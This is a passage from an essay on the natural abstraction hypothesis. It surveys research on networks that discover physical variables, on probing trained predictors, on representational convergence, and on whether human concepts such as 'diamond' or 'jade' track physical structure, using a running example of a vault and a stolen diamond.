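The second system is a better test because the relevant variables look nothing like the original ones. It consists of all the ways to cover a grid with dominoes. Over long distances, the relevant variables are two fields that describe how the dominoes line up and behave like the horizontal and vertical components of an electric field. Physicists found these fields through a clever change of variables. The network learned to summarize each 8-by-8 block with two numbers, one measuring the vertical field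 and the other measuring the sum of the two fields.

Koch-Janusz and Ringel also added pairs of extra spins that tend to agree with each other but have nothing to do with the dominoes. The network gave these spins almost no weight, despite their regular pattern. A standard network trained to reproduce the overall statistics of the domino patterns learned quite different features. What a network learns about matter therefore depends on whether it is trained to capture long-range information or to match the data overall.

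The vertical field and the sum of both fields contain the same information as the two separate fields, so the network's answer is equivalent to the physicists' but not identical. The redundancy theorems also establish only that two descriptions contain the same information, not that they use the same variables. In *Statistical physics through the lens of real-space mutual information*, Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues (2021) estimated mutual information with a better method and matched the network's outputs to quantities in the theory of phase transitions. But *Machine Learning the Operator Content of the Critical Self-Dual Ising-Higgs Gauge Model* (2023) notes that the outputs are generally mixtures of the quantities a theorist would write down.

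It offers two ways to separate these quantities. The first adds noise to the network's output, which limits the information that gets through so much that the network has to encode the single most informative quantity. Researchers can then hold that quantity fixed and train again to find the next one. The second uses symmetry. If the theory says that one quantity changes sign when the system is flipped and another doesn't, researchers can keep only the part of the output that behaves in the required way. *Symmetries and phase diagrams with real-space mutual information neural estimation* (Gökmen, Ringel and colleagues, 2021) shows that some symmetries can be identified from many repeated runs, including symmetries that appear only at large scales, though a physicist still has to know how to use them.

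Koch-Janusz and Ringel describe the algorithm as needing no prior knowledge of the system, but they also chose the block size, the buffer width and the number of summary variables. They supplied the grid too, so the network didn't have to learn which spins were close together. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026), which explores ways to apply these ideas to neural networks, describes the method as well suited to "homogeneous spatial systems", where every region is much like every other. A magnet fits that description, but a vault doesn't, because a block around the diamond needs a different summary from a block of air or wall.

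### How much of a natural latent this finds

*Renormalization group and long-range conditional mutual information in hierarchical models* (2026), a theoretical paper on the same family of methods, clarifies what the mutual information criterion achieves. A summary can keep all of a block's mutual information with everything outside it exactly when someone who has only the summary can reconstruct the block well enough to restore its original relation to the surroundings. In the classical case, they can do this by drawing the block's details at random from their distribution given the summary. The drawn details will differ from the originals, but nothing outside the block could reveal the difference.

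In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, such a summary satisfies mediation between the block and its surroundings, but it needn't satisfy redundancy, because the criterion doesn't require the surroundings to determine the summary.

In the Ising model of a magnet, temperature determines how much you can learn about one part of the grid from a distant part. At the critical temperature, above which the magnet has no overall direction, knowing one spin lets you predict another correctly about 75% of the time if it is four steps away and 61% of the time if it is 100 steps away. The majority direction of a block of spins is still its best single-number summary, but you can't reliably work it out from a distant part of the grid. At 88% of the critical temperature, about 96% of the spins point the same way, so you can tell the magnet's overall direction from almost any handful of them. That direction is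 close to a natural latent. Above the critical temperature, correlations fade so quickly that distant parts of the magnet share almost no information.

Wentworth tuned his random network to a similar boundary, where he expected the most interesting behavior. Most everyday matter is far from such a boundary. A diamond at room temperature is like the cold magnet. Its atoms settled into one arrangement long ago, and any part of the stone is enough to identify it.

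### Variables that change slowly

Chemists use a related method to find information that persists over time. A simulated molecule vibrates trillions of times a second but may take a thousand times longer than one vibration to fold into a new shape, and chemists usually care about the folding. Slow variables like the molecule's shape are good candidates for natural latents between one moment and a later one.

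To find them, you look for a function f of the atoms' positions whose value now predicts its value a little later. First rescale f so that its average is 0 and its variance is 1, then compute

C(τ) = average of f(x at time t) × f(x at time t + τ)

where τ is a delay that the researcher chooses. For a system in equilibrium, no function can score higher than e^(−τ/T), where T is the time the slowest process takes to fade. Researchers can therefore train a network to maximise the score without labelling anything, and a higher score always means a better approximation. With a delay of 40 trillionths of a second, a process that fades over a billionth of a second scores 0.96, while a vibration that fades in one trillionth scores practically zero.

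In *VAMPnets for Deep Learning of Molecular Kinetics*, Mardt, Pasquali and colleagues (2018) used a more general score of this kind on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule that chemists often use for testing. They trained a network to sort the molecule's shapes into six groups, using the coordinates of its ten heavier atoms, so that the molecule moves only slowly from one group to another. Chemists describe the molecule's shape with two angles, which measure how far it has twisted around two of its bonds. The network wasn't given these angles, but its groups formed compact regions on a map of them, so it had found an equivalent of the chemists' description in the form of a list of states.

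The researchers chose the delay and the number of groups, and lined up the snapshots so that the molecule's tumbling through space wouldn't count as a change of shape. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* describes a more recent version for systems that change over time. This version resembles the mutual information method and has recovered important features of complex physical and biological systems.

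Slowness is a weak guide to what people care about, though. If a simulation crosses some barrier only once, "before or after the crossing" will look like its slowest variable, whatever the barrier is. In the vault, a delay of one second would pick out the diamond's position, but also the position of every chair and every scratch on the wall. The method also can't find a variable that stays constant. If nobody steals the diamond during the simulation, its presence never changes and can't be rescaled to a variance of 1, so the training runs would have to include some thefts.

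### State variables from video

All these methods start from atoms or spins whose positions the researcher already knows, whereas Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Automated Discovery of Fundamental Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, started from pixels. They filmed or simulated moving objects and trained a network with a narrow middle layer to predict the next frames of each video from the previous ones. They then estimated how many dimensions the values in that layer filled, and trained a second network to compress those values into that many numbers.

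One of their systems was a double pendulum, a rod that swings from the end of another rod. Physicists describe it with four variables, an angle and a speed of rotation for each rod. The researchers estimated the number of variables from video and got about 4.7, which they considered close enough to settle on four. They got about 8 for a lava lamp and about 25 for a fire, systems for which nobody has an agreed list of variables. These numbers are small for such complicated systems, but a video shows only what the camera can resolve, and a short one covers only some of the shapes a fire can take.

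Identifying the four variables was harder than counting them. Two corresponded loosely to the angles of the rods, but the researchers couldn't work out what the other two meant. This is to be expected, because if four numbers describe the pendulum completely, so do any four others from which you can calculate them, such as a set that replaces the two angles with their sum and difference. All of these sets predict the next frame equally well, so training the network for accuracy doesn't favor the variables physicists use.

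Hod Lipson, one of the researchers, had worked on an earlier program that avoided this problem by starting with familiar variables. In 2009, he and Michael Schmidt gave a computer motion-tracking data from pendulums and other devices, and it searched through formulas until it found energy laws and other standard equations. They said it needed no prior knowledge of physics, but Hillar and Sommer showed in 2012 that the program's method of scoring formulas already included Newton's second law and a standard framework of mechanics.

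AI-Newton, a system that Fang, Jian and colleagues presented in 2025, receives only positions, times and the settings of 46 simulated mechanics experiments, with no variables for mass, force or energy. It proposes new quantities and keeps those that lead to simpler laws covering more of the experiments. It found quantities that correspond to mass and energy, along with Newton's second law and his law of gravity. Its designers chose how it may combine quantities and what counts as simple, and they tested it on a subject where they already knew the answers. Still, unlike mutual information or accurate prediction of the next frame, the preference for short laws that hold across experiments provides a basis for choosing mass over some mixture of mass and speed.

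## What trained predictors represent

The methods in the previous section found large-scale variables because researchers scored them on long-range information, slow change or short laws. Ordinary training scores a network only on its predictions. A network could predict video well and still have no variable for the diamond, or have one in a form that no simple reporter can read.

### Reading a network with a probe

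Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a small model that uses those numbers to predict some fact about the input, such as whether a picture contains a ball. Researchers record the activations for inputs where they already know the fact, and train the probe on them without changing the network. Most use a *linear* probe, which computes only a weighted sum, because a model that simple can't compute much on its own.

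A probe can fit some of its target regardless of what the network represents. A probe with 768 weights, fitted to 7,000 examples, will account for about 11% of the variation in the target even if the activations are random numbers. With 7,000 weights, it would account for all of it. Testing the probe on new examples catches this. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang suggested also training the same probe on random labels. If it learns those nearly as well as the real labels, its success with the real ones is weak evidence about the network.

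A probe that passes both checks shows that the activations contain the fact in a simple form, but not that the network uses it. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that many descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations, and a probe can't distinguish the one that drives the network's behavior. The result also depends on how the researcher labels the fact. For networks trained on the board game Othello, probes gave different results when researchers labelled each disc as the current player's or the opponent's instead of as black or white.

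A stronger test of what a network represents is to change its activations. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a circuit that takes four bits, checks whether the first two match and whether the last two match, and outputs whether those two answers agree. A small neural network computes the same thing. To show that two of its units stand for "the first two match", you replace their values with the ones they take on another input, and check that the output changes as the circuit's would if you made the same replacement there.

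The network passes this test, but the circuit isn't the only possible description. A second circuit stores "the first two match" and the final answer, but not "the last two match". Its variables can be translated one-to-one into those of the first circuit, and the choice between the two depends on which changes to the system we treat as basic. Geiger and colleagues warn that loose rules about acceptable mappings can allow too many claims about what a system represents.

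### When a probe works on new cases

A probe for the vault has to work on scenes unlike its training examples, so the network has to represent a concept in a consistent way. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, study this with two facts about an object, its shape (square or circle) and its colour (red or blue). If you subtract the average activations for red circles from those for red squares, you get an arrow that points towards "square" among red things. Blue things give a second arrow. The cosine of the angle between the two, α, is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If you train a probe on red things and use it on blue ones, its error rate is about

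Φ(−α × d / 2σ)

where d is the length of the blue arrow, σ is the spread of the blue examples along the probe's direction, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

For the vault, replace shape with whether the diamond is there, and colour with whether the plan is simple or sophisticated. If d is six times σ, the probe is wrong on about 0.1% of the sophisticated plans when α is 1, 4% when it is 0.6 and 27% when it is 0.2. (The formula also assumes that someone has re-centred the probe's scores for the new scenes, which is hard to do without knowing how many of them lose the diamond.)

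Earlier theories predicted that α would reach 1 by the end of training. In practice it often doesn't. In a network that Yang and colleagues trained on pictures of simple 3D shapes, α changed direction during training and levelled off well below 1. They solve the training process exactly for a simplified two-layer network and find that it ends at

α = (1 − √(ν_in × ν_out)) / (1 + √(ν_in × ν_out))

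Here ν measures how strongly the data depend on the exclusive-or of shape and colour, relative to shape alone. The exclusive-or puts red squares and blue circles in one group and everything else in the other. The network's inputs and its training targets each have their own ν. If both are 0.25, α is 0.6.

If either ν is zero, α is 1. A classifier whose targets are separate labels for shape and colour meets this condition, and it is the case the earlier theories were meant for. A video predictor's targets are frames, and a diamond's effect on a frame depends on the lighting and on whether anything is in front of the lens. So neither ν is likely to be zero, and we should expect "the diamond is there" to be only partly linear in such a network.

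In this theory, α also rises with the number of layers, and the nonlinear step in each layer lowers it. When Yang and colleagues removed this step from the image model DINOv3 and the language model Gemma 4, linear probes worked better on new cases.

### A model that predicts orbits

Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them with the force of gravity. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns the force that explains them. They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million sequences of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

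They didn't probe the activations. They looked at how the model generalises from a little new data, reasoning that a learner's assumptions show in how it fills gaps. In Newton's mechanics, the state of a solar system consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with a different linear function of this state as the answer, and trained the model further on each one. For every pair of inputs, they then computed

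I(x, x′) = −average over datasets of (answer for x − answer for x′)²

They compared this with the same quantity for an "oracle", a learner that receives the true state. If a model relied on the state, the pairs of inputs for which it gave similar answers would be the same as the oracle's. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly identical states.

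Next they trained it to predict gravitational force. Even with 1% of the true forces in our solar system as examples, it predicted force vectors poorly. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its predictions followed. The program found a different wrong law for each of five samples of solar systems. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m)), where m is a mass, and didn't include distance at all. The same program recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions every time.

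Part of this test seems unfair. The force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass hardly affects the orbit, for the same reason that heavy and light objects fall at the same rate. No predictor could learn the mass from positions, whereas the oracle received it. The missing mass might explain some of the strange formulas, but it doesn't explain the poor force vectors in our own solar system, since every true vector points at the sun whatever the planet's mass.

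The Othello results are more like the vault example. Vafa and colleagues trained several kinds of network to predict legal moves, and the top prediction was legal about 90% of the time. When they trained a network further to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real one. On new tasks, all the networks also tended to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. They had kept enough information about the board to predict the next move, much as a video predictor might keep enough about the room to predict the next frame.

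Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attribute the orbit result to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. Vafa's team cut each axis into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide, and gave every bin its own random starting code, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. When Liu and colleagues probed the trained model's codes for position, the probe accounted for only 86% of the variation (R² = 0.86). Without accurate positions, a model can't compute distances, so it can't compute a law that depends on distance squared.

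They then trained transformers on plain coordinates, adding noise to the past positions so that errors wouldn't build up. What the probes found depended on how many past positions the model could see:

| Past positions | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The model fitted a curve, as Kepler did, when it was given a long history of positions, and used a method like Newton's when it was given two. Curve fitting gave better long-range predictions because noise affected it less.

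This answers only part of the objection. With two positions, force is almost unavoidable, because the next position is roughly

2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)²

In Liu and colleagues' data, the sun stays fixed and always has the same pull, so acceleration and force are effectively the same quantity, which a model must compute to predict well. They also measured success with linear probes and didn't repeat the test of whether force carries over to new tasks.

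Their result does show that one dataset can lead to two different sets of variables, even in very simple physics. Both sets are at least familiar to people, and they contain much the same information because the planet's current position determines the force on it. The theorems about natural latents would therefore hardly distinguish them, but a linear reader would, because it depends on the form of the information.

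### Do different networks agree?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, according to which neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they improve, even when some learn from images and others from text. Cifuentes summarises three reasons supporters give: training favours simple solutions; larger networks can represent more solutions, so they are more likely to have one in common; and fewer solutions work as a network has to do more tasks. The hypothesis is close to Wentworth's convergence claim, except that it leaves open what the shared model contains.

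One way to test whether an image model and a language model represent things similarly is to compare neighbours. Using 1,024 captioned pictures, researchers find the ten other pictures whose activations in the image model are most similar to each picture's. They do the same for its caption in the language model, then count how many of the ten match. If the models were unrelated, about 1% would match. Other measures, such as *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), compare the whole pattern of similarities.

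*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that network size alone can raise these scores. With a fixed number of pictures, CKA rises as the activations get more dimensions, even if the two models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer model and a 40-layer model have 960 pairs of layers, so chance alone can produce a good score. Bigger networks are usually wider and deeper, so they would seem to converge even if they were not.

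To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and repeated the whole comparison each time, including the search for the best layers. They counted only the agreement above what shuffled captions produced. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when agreement was measured with CKA. They conclude that the global trend largely disappears, although a correlation of 0.45 remains. When agreement was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85.

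The models increasingly agreed on which items are most alike, but not on the distances between them, even among close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis? Structure over Geometry* (2026) extends this distinction between relations and distances to larger scales.

Shared neighbours are some evidence for convergence, but they wouldn't help much in the vault. A diamond and a good photograph of a diamond look alike, so two image models would probably both represent them as neighbours. Their agreement wouldn't show whether either model has a variable for the real stone.

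### Models trained on atoms

Some networks take the positions of atoms and predict energy and forces. A particle simulation can use these predictions to compute how its atoms move, so these networks are the trained models closest to the microphysical level. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models, including many of this kind. Others took proteins or *SMILES strings* (molecules written as lines of text) as input, and a few were ordinary language models.

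The better a model was at predicting the energy of materials, the more its activations resembled those of the most accurate model. Activations were also similar between models that take strings as input and models that take atomic positions, more so than between language and vision models. For proteins, the similarity between sequence models and structure models was nearly twice the highest similarity between string and position models for small molecules.

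The activations also varied along few dimensions, about five for a standard set of small molecules and eight to ten for more varied sets of materials and molecules. A molecule in the first set can have 29 atoms, and therefore 87 coordinates, but the molecules are all near their lowest-energy shapes, which leaves less to describe. The small number of dimensions fits abstractability, at least for a summary that only has to give the energy.

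Some of the agreement follows from the method, because Edamadaka and colleagues compared the last hidden layer, from which these models compute the energy. The layers of two accurate models must therefore share at least that information. But using one layer per model avoids the search across layers that inflated the Platonic scores. They made most measurements on 50,000 structures, enough to keep the effect of width small, but one plot of convergence on small molecules uses a global measure and only 1,000 structures.

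Agreement between models also turned out to be a poor sign of understanding. Most of the models that took atomic positions as input had trained on OMat24, a large dataset of materials. On materials from that dataset, accurate models had similar representations, while weak ones differed in many ways. On larger molecules, which were far from anything most of the models had trained on, nearly all of them made poor predictions, yet their activations contained almost the same information. Edamadaka and colleagues interpret this as a collapse in which the models lose the same important details. Two reporters could likewise agree about an unfamiliar plan because both models had lost the same details.

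MACE-OFF, which was trained on small molecules, predicted their energies well, but its representations had little in common with those of the other accurate models. Edamadaka and colleagues suspect that it found a narrow solution, and it does worse than one of the others on a broader test. Still, accuracy on familiar molecules did not require the variables that the other models shared.

### The shared-data objection

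Models might agree because they learn from the same human-made data, rather than because the world has natural summaries. People choose what to photograph, how to frame it and how to caption it. If every network trained on these captioned photos has a concept of "dog", those choices may be the reason.

Gröger and colleagues' study can't exclude the possibility that models agree because their data share a common source. Its pictures and captions come from Wikipedia, and all the image models learned from pictures people had chosen. Two of the five model families also learned from captions. The study's correction for chance agreement doesn't remove agreement due to a common source.

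The study of scientific models is less open to the objection, because physics calculations rather than human labelers produced most of the energies and forces. But people chose which materials to include, and many of the models share a training set. Edamadaka and colleagues' results partly support the objection. On familiar materials, two models with different designs and the same training data agreed more than two models with the same design and different data. Their best evidence against the objection is that models trained on SMILES strings agree with models trained on atomic positions, although the datasets differ. But a SMILES string lists atoms and bonds, so it already contains the chemist's idea of a bond.

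The orbit experiments use no human labels, since all their data come from Newton's equations. They also provide the weakest evidence for convergence. Even without human influence, the networks didn't converge on a single set of variables, and Liu and colleagues could switch between two sets by changing how much of the orbit's history the model used.

A clean test would train different networks on separate physical recordings that nobody had chosen for being interesting, then compare the networks using corrected scores on data new to all of them. None of these studies does that. For a vault whose predictor learns from ordinary video, the source of the agreement may not matter much at first, because concepts learned from human data are still human concepts, but it matters once the plans go beyond anything in that data.

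### Objects behind a screen

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reports the test closest to the vault scenario. The test used V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta. Its encoder turns patches of video into activations, and its predictor fills in the activations for masked patches.

Xie and Alanwar rendered clips of a ball rolling across a textured background. At some moment, a mask covers the strip along the ball's path. In one version of the clip the ball continues behind the mask, and in the other it vanishes. Everything outside the mask is identical, so the predictor gets the same input for both versions. For each moment, they used 60 scenes to check which version's activations the prediction was closer to.

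In the middle-sized of the three models tested, the prediction for a moving ball was closer to "ball present" in 92% of scenes at first, but in none after 0.27 seconds. Predictions were better when the ball had stopped before the mask appeared, averaging 41%, but copying the last visible activations would have scored at least 97%. The largest model did no better. When 90% of the rest of the picture was also masked, as in the model's original training, the middle-sized model kept predicting the moving ball for 1.1 seconds.

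The failure arose after the encoder. In clips where a box closed over the ball and moved away, a linear probe on the encoder's activations for the box detected whether it held the ball with at least 91% accuracy. The encoder processes the whole clip at once, so this isn't quite memory. When Xie and Alanwar applied the encoder's probe to the predictor's output, it found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second, and in none later.

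But a new probe, trained on the predictor's output, distinguished scenes with a ball in the box from scenes without one at least 99% of the time. The output contained traces of what had happened earlier, but not in the form the encoder uses for a ball in that place. Someone who ran only the new probe might have concluded that the predictor was tracking the ball.

Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts video one chunk at a time, did better with objects that didn't move. When a box that hadn't moved opened after about two seconds, the model predicted that the ball would be there in 87% of scenes, compared with only 23% when the box had carried the ball along.

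What these models represent depends heavily on training. After 3,000 training steps on synthetic clips of balls in boxes, V-JEPA 2's predictor went from almost never predicting the ball in a moving box to always predicting it. The same training raised its score on IntPhys, a benchmark of intuitive physics, from 84.2% to 93.3%. Training on clips in which nothing moves also raised the score, so a good IntPhys score isn't evidence that a model tracks hidden objects. The masks used in training also changed what a smaller version of the model learned from the same collection of manipulation videos. With one kind of mask, it learned to extrapolate a moving ball's motion for over a second but lost track of a stationary ball. With a mixture of masks, it learned to predict that a hidden ball stays where it was last visible.

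These clips are short and mostly artificial, and filling in masked patches requires less memory of a diamond than forecasting a theft minutes later. The failures may be weak evidence about a much more capable system, but one of them closely resembles the thief's trick. Xie and Alanwar took videos of real hands and added a coin to the open palm before the hand closed. In some clips, the coin disappeared in full view 0.8 seconds before the hand closed. A predictor trained only on hands with a coin and hands that never had one predicted a coin in every one of these clips when the hand reopened, because it had learned that a hand that once held a coin still holds it.

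Training the encoder too, and adding clips with the coin removed, fixed this in new clips, including some from people the model had never seen. But only five of the new clips had a version with the coin removed. The method also needs examples of the removal, which nobody can supply for a theft they don't know how to recognise.

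## Which human concepts follow physical structure

A network might learn every natural summary of the vault, but its owners would still have trouble asking it questions if their words referred to something else. Wentworth expects this problem to be uncommon because he thinks most human concepts are natural.

In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an interview with Filan, Wentworth gives the everyday evidence that a baby can learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. A learner with no preference among the possible ways to sort one-megabyte pictures into apples and non-apples would need, by his rough count, about 2^1,000,000 labelled pictures. So babies must start with strong expectations about what words stand for. This shows that people share such expectations, but not that the expectations come from the world. Babies and parents have the same kind of brain, and a quirk of that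 brain would help a baby guess what its parent means even if no other kind of learner would make the same guess.

Diamonds are a good test, because chemists know exactly what they are made of and jewellers still argue about what the word covers.

### What the word "diamond" requires

The US Federal Trade Commission advises jewellers on how to avoid misleading customers. Its *Guides for the Jewelry, Precious Metals, and Pewter Industries* (2018) define a diamond as a mineral of essentially pure carbon crystallised in the isometric (cubic) system. The mineral has a hardness of 10, a density about 3.52 times that of water and a refractive index of 2.42.

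These properties occur together. Anyone who has identified the crystal from a thousand atoms can predict the other three, and also that the stone conducts heat several times better than copper. John Stuart Mill argued in 1843 that the members of a real kind share indefinitely many properties beyond the ones people used to pick them out, whereas the members of an arbitrary grouping, such as white things, have little else in common. The carbon lattice passes Mill's test and also meets Wentworth and Lorell's redundancy condition, which is similar but concerns the parts of a thing instead of its properties.

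The FTC adds requirements that don't follow physical structure. A seller may call a stone simply a "diamond" only if it has at least 17 polished, symmetrically arranged facets, though there is no physical threshold at 17. With 16, the seller has to disclose the number of facets and the shape, or use a name like "rose diamond". "Flawless" means that a skilled grader sees no blemishes at tenfold magnification, so a stronger lens would change which stones qualify.

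"Gemstone" depends even less on structure. The word covers crystals like ruby, but also opal, which is mostly disordered silica, and amber, which is fossil resin. Their common feature is that people find them attractive, wear them and pay for them. A program could detect gemstones from traces of this use, such as facets and gold settings, but it would not find an arrangement of atoms common to all of them.

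The biggest dispute over what counts as a diamond is about origin. The older US definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Definition and misuse of the word "diamond"* (2012), began with "a natural mineral". The FTC deleted "natural" in 2018 because laboratories now grow stones with essentially the same optical, physical and chemical properties as mined ones, and it concluded that these are diamonds too. Sellers must still make clear that a laboratory-grown stone didn't come from a mine, and they may not call it "real" or "genuine".

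The FTC treats pearls differently. Under the same guides, a pearl must form inside a mollusc without humans causing the process in any way. If a farmer plants a bead inside the shell and the mollusc coats it with nacre, the result is a "cultured pearl", and the seller has to make clear that it is not a pearl.

Other authorities have applied the pearl rule to diamonds. In 2015 the International Organization for Standardization defined diamond as "created by nature", as the diamond-trading group Rapaport pointed out when the FTC changed its definition. Rapaport's chairman complained that the FTC had considered only physical properties and ignored scarcity and value. India adopted a modified version of the international standard as IS 19469:2025. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India's New Rule*, "diamond" on its own now applies only to natural stones there. Bates reports in *Russia Requires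 Lab-Growns Be Called "Synthetics"* that Russia has joined Belgium and France in requiring the word "synthetic". In September 2026 the World Jewellery Confederation also endorsed "synthetic", reversing its 2010 position, according to IDEX Online's *CIBJO Backs 'Synthetic' Terminology for Lab Growns*.

The Gemological Institute of America (GIA) has also changed how it grades laboratory-grown diamonds. It used broad categories in 2006 and, from 2020, the full system it uses for mined diamonds. GIA announced in *Change reflects narrow color and clarity range of the manufactured product* (2025) that it would stop describing their colour and clarity in mined-diamond terms. The trade magazine JCK counts this as GIA's third system for the same product.

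A stone's origin is a physical fact, just as its lattice is, so a definition of "diamond" that depends on origin is not purely a social convention. Most stones carry a record of their origin. Most mined diamonds contain nitrogen atoms that have gathered into clusters over hundreds of millions of years or more, while the nitrogen in a laboratory-grown stone is usually scattered or nearly absent. Since this pattern runs through the crystal, a laboratory can usually identify a stone's origin from a small part of it. "Has the lattice" and "came from a mine" are both good candidates for natural summaries, and the regulators disagree about which one should define "diamond".

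Wentworth suggests that we can recognise a word with no natural concept behind it by the confusion that arises whenever people use it with each other, because nobody has quite the same concept. The jewellers aren't confused in this way, since a miner and a laboratory owner would agree on which stones have the lattice and which came out of the ground. Wentworth also told Filan that some words are "under social pressure to be bad abstractions". He had politics in mind, but in the jewellers' case commercial pressure affects only which of two good abstractions a word refers to.

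### A perfect copy on the pedestal

If a thief copies the owner's diamond atom for atom, puts the copy on the pedestal and leaves with the original, both stones are diamonds. But only the original is genuine by the FTC's rule and is the diamond the owner left there yesterday. No test of the stone on the pedestal could reveal either difference, because the two stones have the same structure.

Whether a diamond is the same one as yesterday depends on its path through time, as it does for the chair that someone might have swapped for a lookalike. If a thief swapped the diamond, a program with an exact microstate of everything the thief affected could find the swap by running deterministic laws of motion backwards, but it would be getting the answer from the earlier states it recomputed.

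An observer has to look often to follow an object's path and keep track of which object it is. Suppose two identical stones move around a table at up to a metre a second and never come within four centimetres of each other. A camera that takes 60 pictures a second will catch each stone within 1.7 centimetres of its last position, so you can always tell which is which. If the camera takes one picture a minute, the stones could swap places between pictures, and you couldn't tell from the pictures whether they had.

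Knowing the whole path still doesn't settle every case. The thief could take every second atom out of the original and fill the gaps in both halves with fresh carbon. He would then have two complete stones, each with half of the owner's atoms. Philosophers have argued about similar cases since ancient Athens, where people replaced the planks of Theseus's ship one by one. People can agree on where every plank or atom went and still disagree about whether the ship is the same, because they still have to decide how to use the word "same".

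People care about such histories from an early age. In 2008 the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed young children a box that appeared to copy objects. Children who were attached to a particular toy or blanket mostly wanted the original back. Six-year-olds also valued an object that had supposedly belonged to Queen Elizabeth II more highly than its copy. So a concept can matter a great deal to people even when no measurement of an object can show whether the concept applies to it.

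### Jade, water and whales

Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that words like "gold" and "water" refer to whatever hidden structure the familiar samples share, even before anyone knows what that structure is. On this account, "diamond" already referred to crystalline carbon when people knew only that diamonds were hard and sparkly. This would strongly support the natural abstraction hypothesis, since human words would follow physical structure even when their users didn't know what it was.

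Putnam himself mentioned the awkward case of "jade", which covers two minerals with different crystal structures. Nephrite is a silicate of calcium and magnesium, while jadeite is a silicate of sodium and aluminium and is about a tenth denser. Both are tough stones that take a high polish and come in similar greens. The French mineralogist Alexis Damour established the chemical difference in 1863, but both minerals kept the name.

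The philosopher Joseph LaPorte argued in 2004, based on the history, that ignorance doesn't explain this. Chinese carvers had worked nephrite for thousands of years before large amounts of jadeite arrived from Burma in the eighteenth century. They could tell it was a different stone, but they came to call it jade anyway. LaPorte concludes that the word's earlier use had left open whether jadeite counted as jade, and that speakers settled the question later. The same thing is now happening to "diamond", with different results in the United States and India.

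Ruby and sapphire are two words for one mineral, corundum, whereas jade is one word for two minerals. The colours of ruby and sapphire come from traces of other elements, such as chromium in ruby. Emerald is likewise a variety name, for green beryl, and under the FTC's rules on such names, a seller who calls golden beryl "yellow emerald" may be misleading the customer.

Even the concept of water follows chemical composition only loosely. In 1994 the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people to estimate how much H2O various liquids contain. They estimated that tea contains more H2O than swamp water, although they call only swamp water "water". A liquid's source and use also affected what they called it.

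Members of a biological kind seldom all share one hidden structure. Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, proposed that a species is a cluster of properties that tend to occur together because of some mechanism, such as common descent or interbreeding. A member can lack some of these properties, as a three-legged dog does. Wentworth similarly treats words as labels for clusters of similar things, with clear centres and unclear edges.

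Filan asked Wentworth about whales, which people used to count as fish. Wentworth didn't accept that those people had missed a natural concept. He said a whale belongs at least partly to both the fish and mammal clusters, and the natural versions of the two concepts needn't exclude each other. Someone who studies the shape of whale bodies will learn more from fish. "Mammal" is far more useful for studying metabolism and genes, which interest biologists more, and once people could read DNA, the evolutionary tree became the obvious way to classify animals.

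John Dupré has defended a more general version of this answer, which he calls *promiscuous realism*. He thinks that nature contains many real groupings that cut across each other, and that people choose among them for their own purposes. Botanists used to put onions and garlic in the lily family, which was reasonable for botany but useless to a florist. If Dupré is right, abstractability still holds but human-compatibility becomes weaker, because a person and a machine could both use natural groupings of the same plants and still mean different things by "lily".

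### How well do folk categories match species?

Independent societies seem to arrive at many of the same concepts. Hu gives the example of water, which many cultures recognise as a drinkable substance that flows, freezes and boils. He also points out that one dictionary entry is enough to link the English and Chinese words for "horse" because speakers of both languages already have the concept, whereas someone from a culture without horses would need a long description of their anatomy and behaviour.

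The best quantitative evidence comes from the names of plants and animals, because biologists can check them against species. When the ornithologist Ernst Mayr worked in the mountains of New Guinea in the 1920s, he distinguished 137 species of birds. The people he lived with had 136 names for them, using one name for two similar-looking species of warbler.

The evidence from plants is less clear. Brent Berlin, Dennis Breedlove and Peter Raven studied the plant names of the Tzeltal, a Maya people in southern Mexico. In 1966 they reported that only about a third of a sample of 200 names matched a single botanical species, and they took this as evidence against a close fit between folk and scientific classification. They later decided that they had counted at the wrong level. In 1974 they examined 471 basic categories, comparable to "oak" rather than "white oak", and found that about 60% corresponded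 to exactly one species. Most of the others covered several species. The match therefore depends on which level of the folk classification researchers compare, and they can choose that level after seeing the data.

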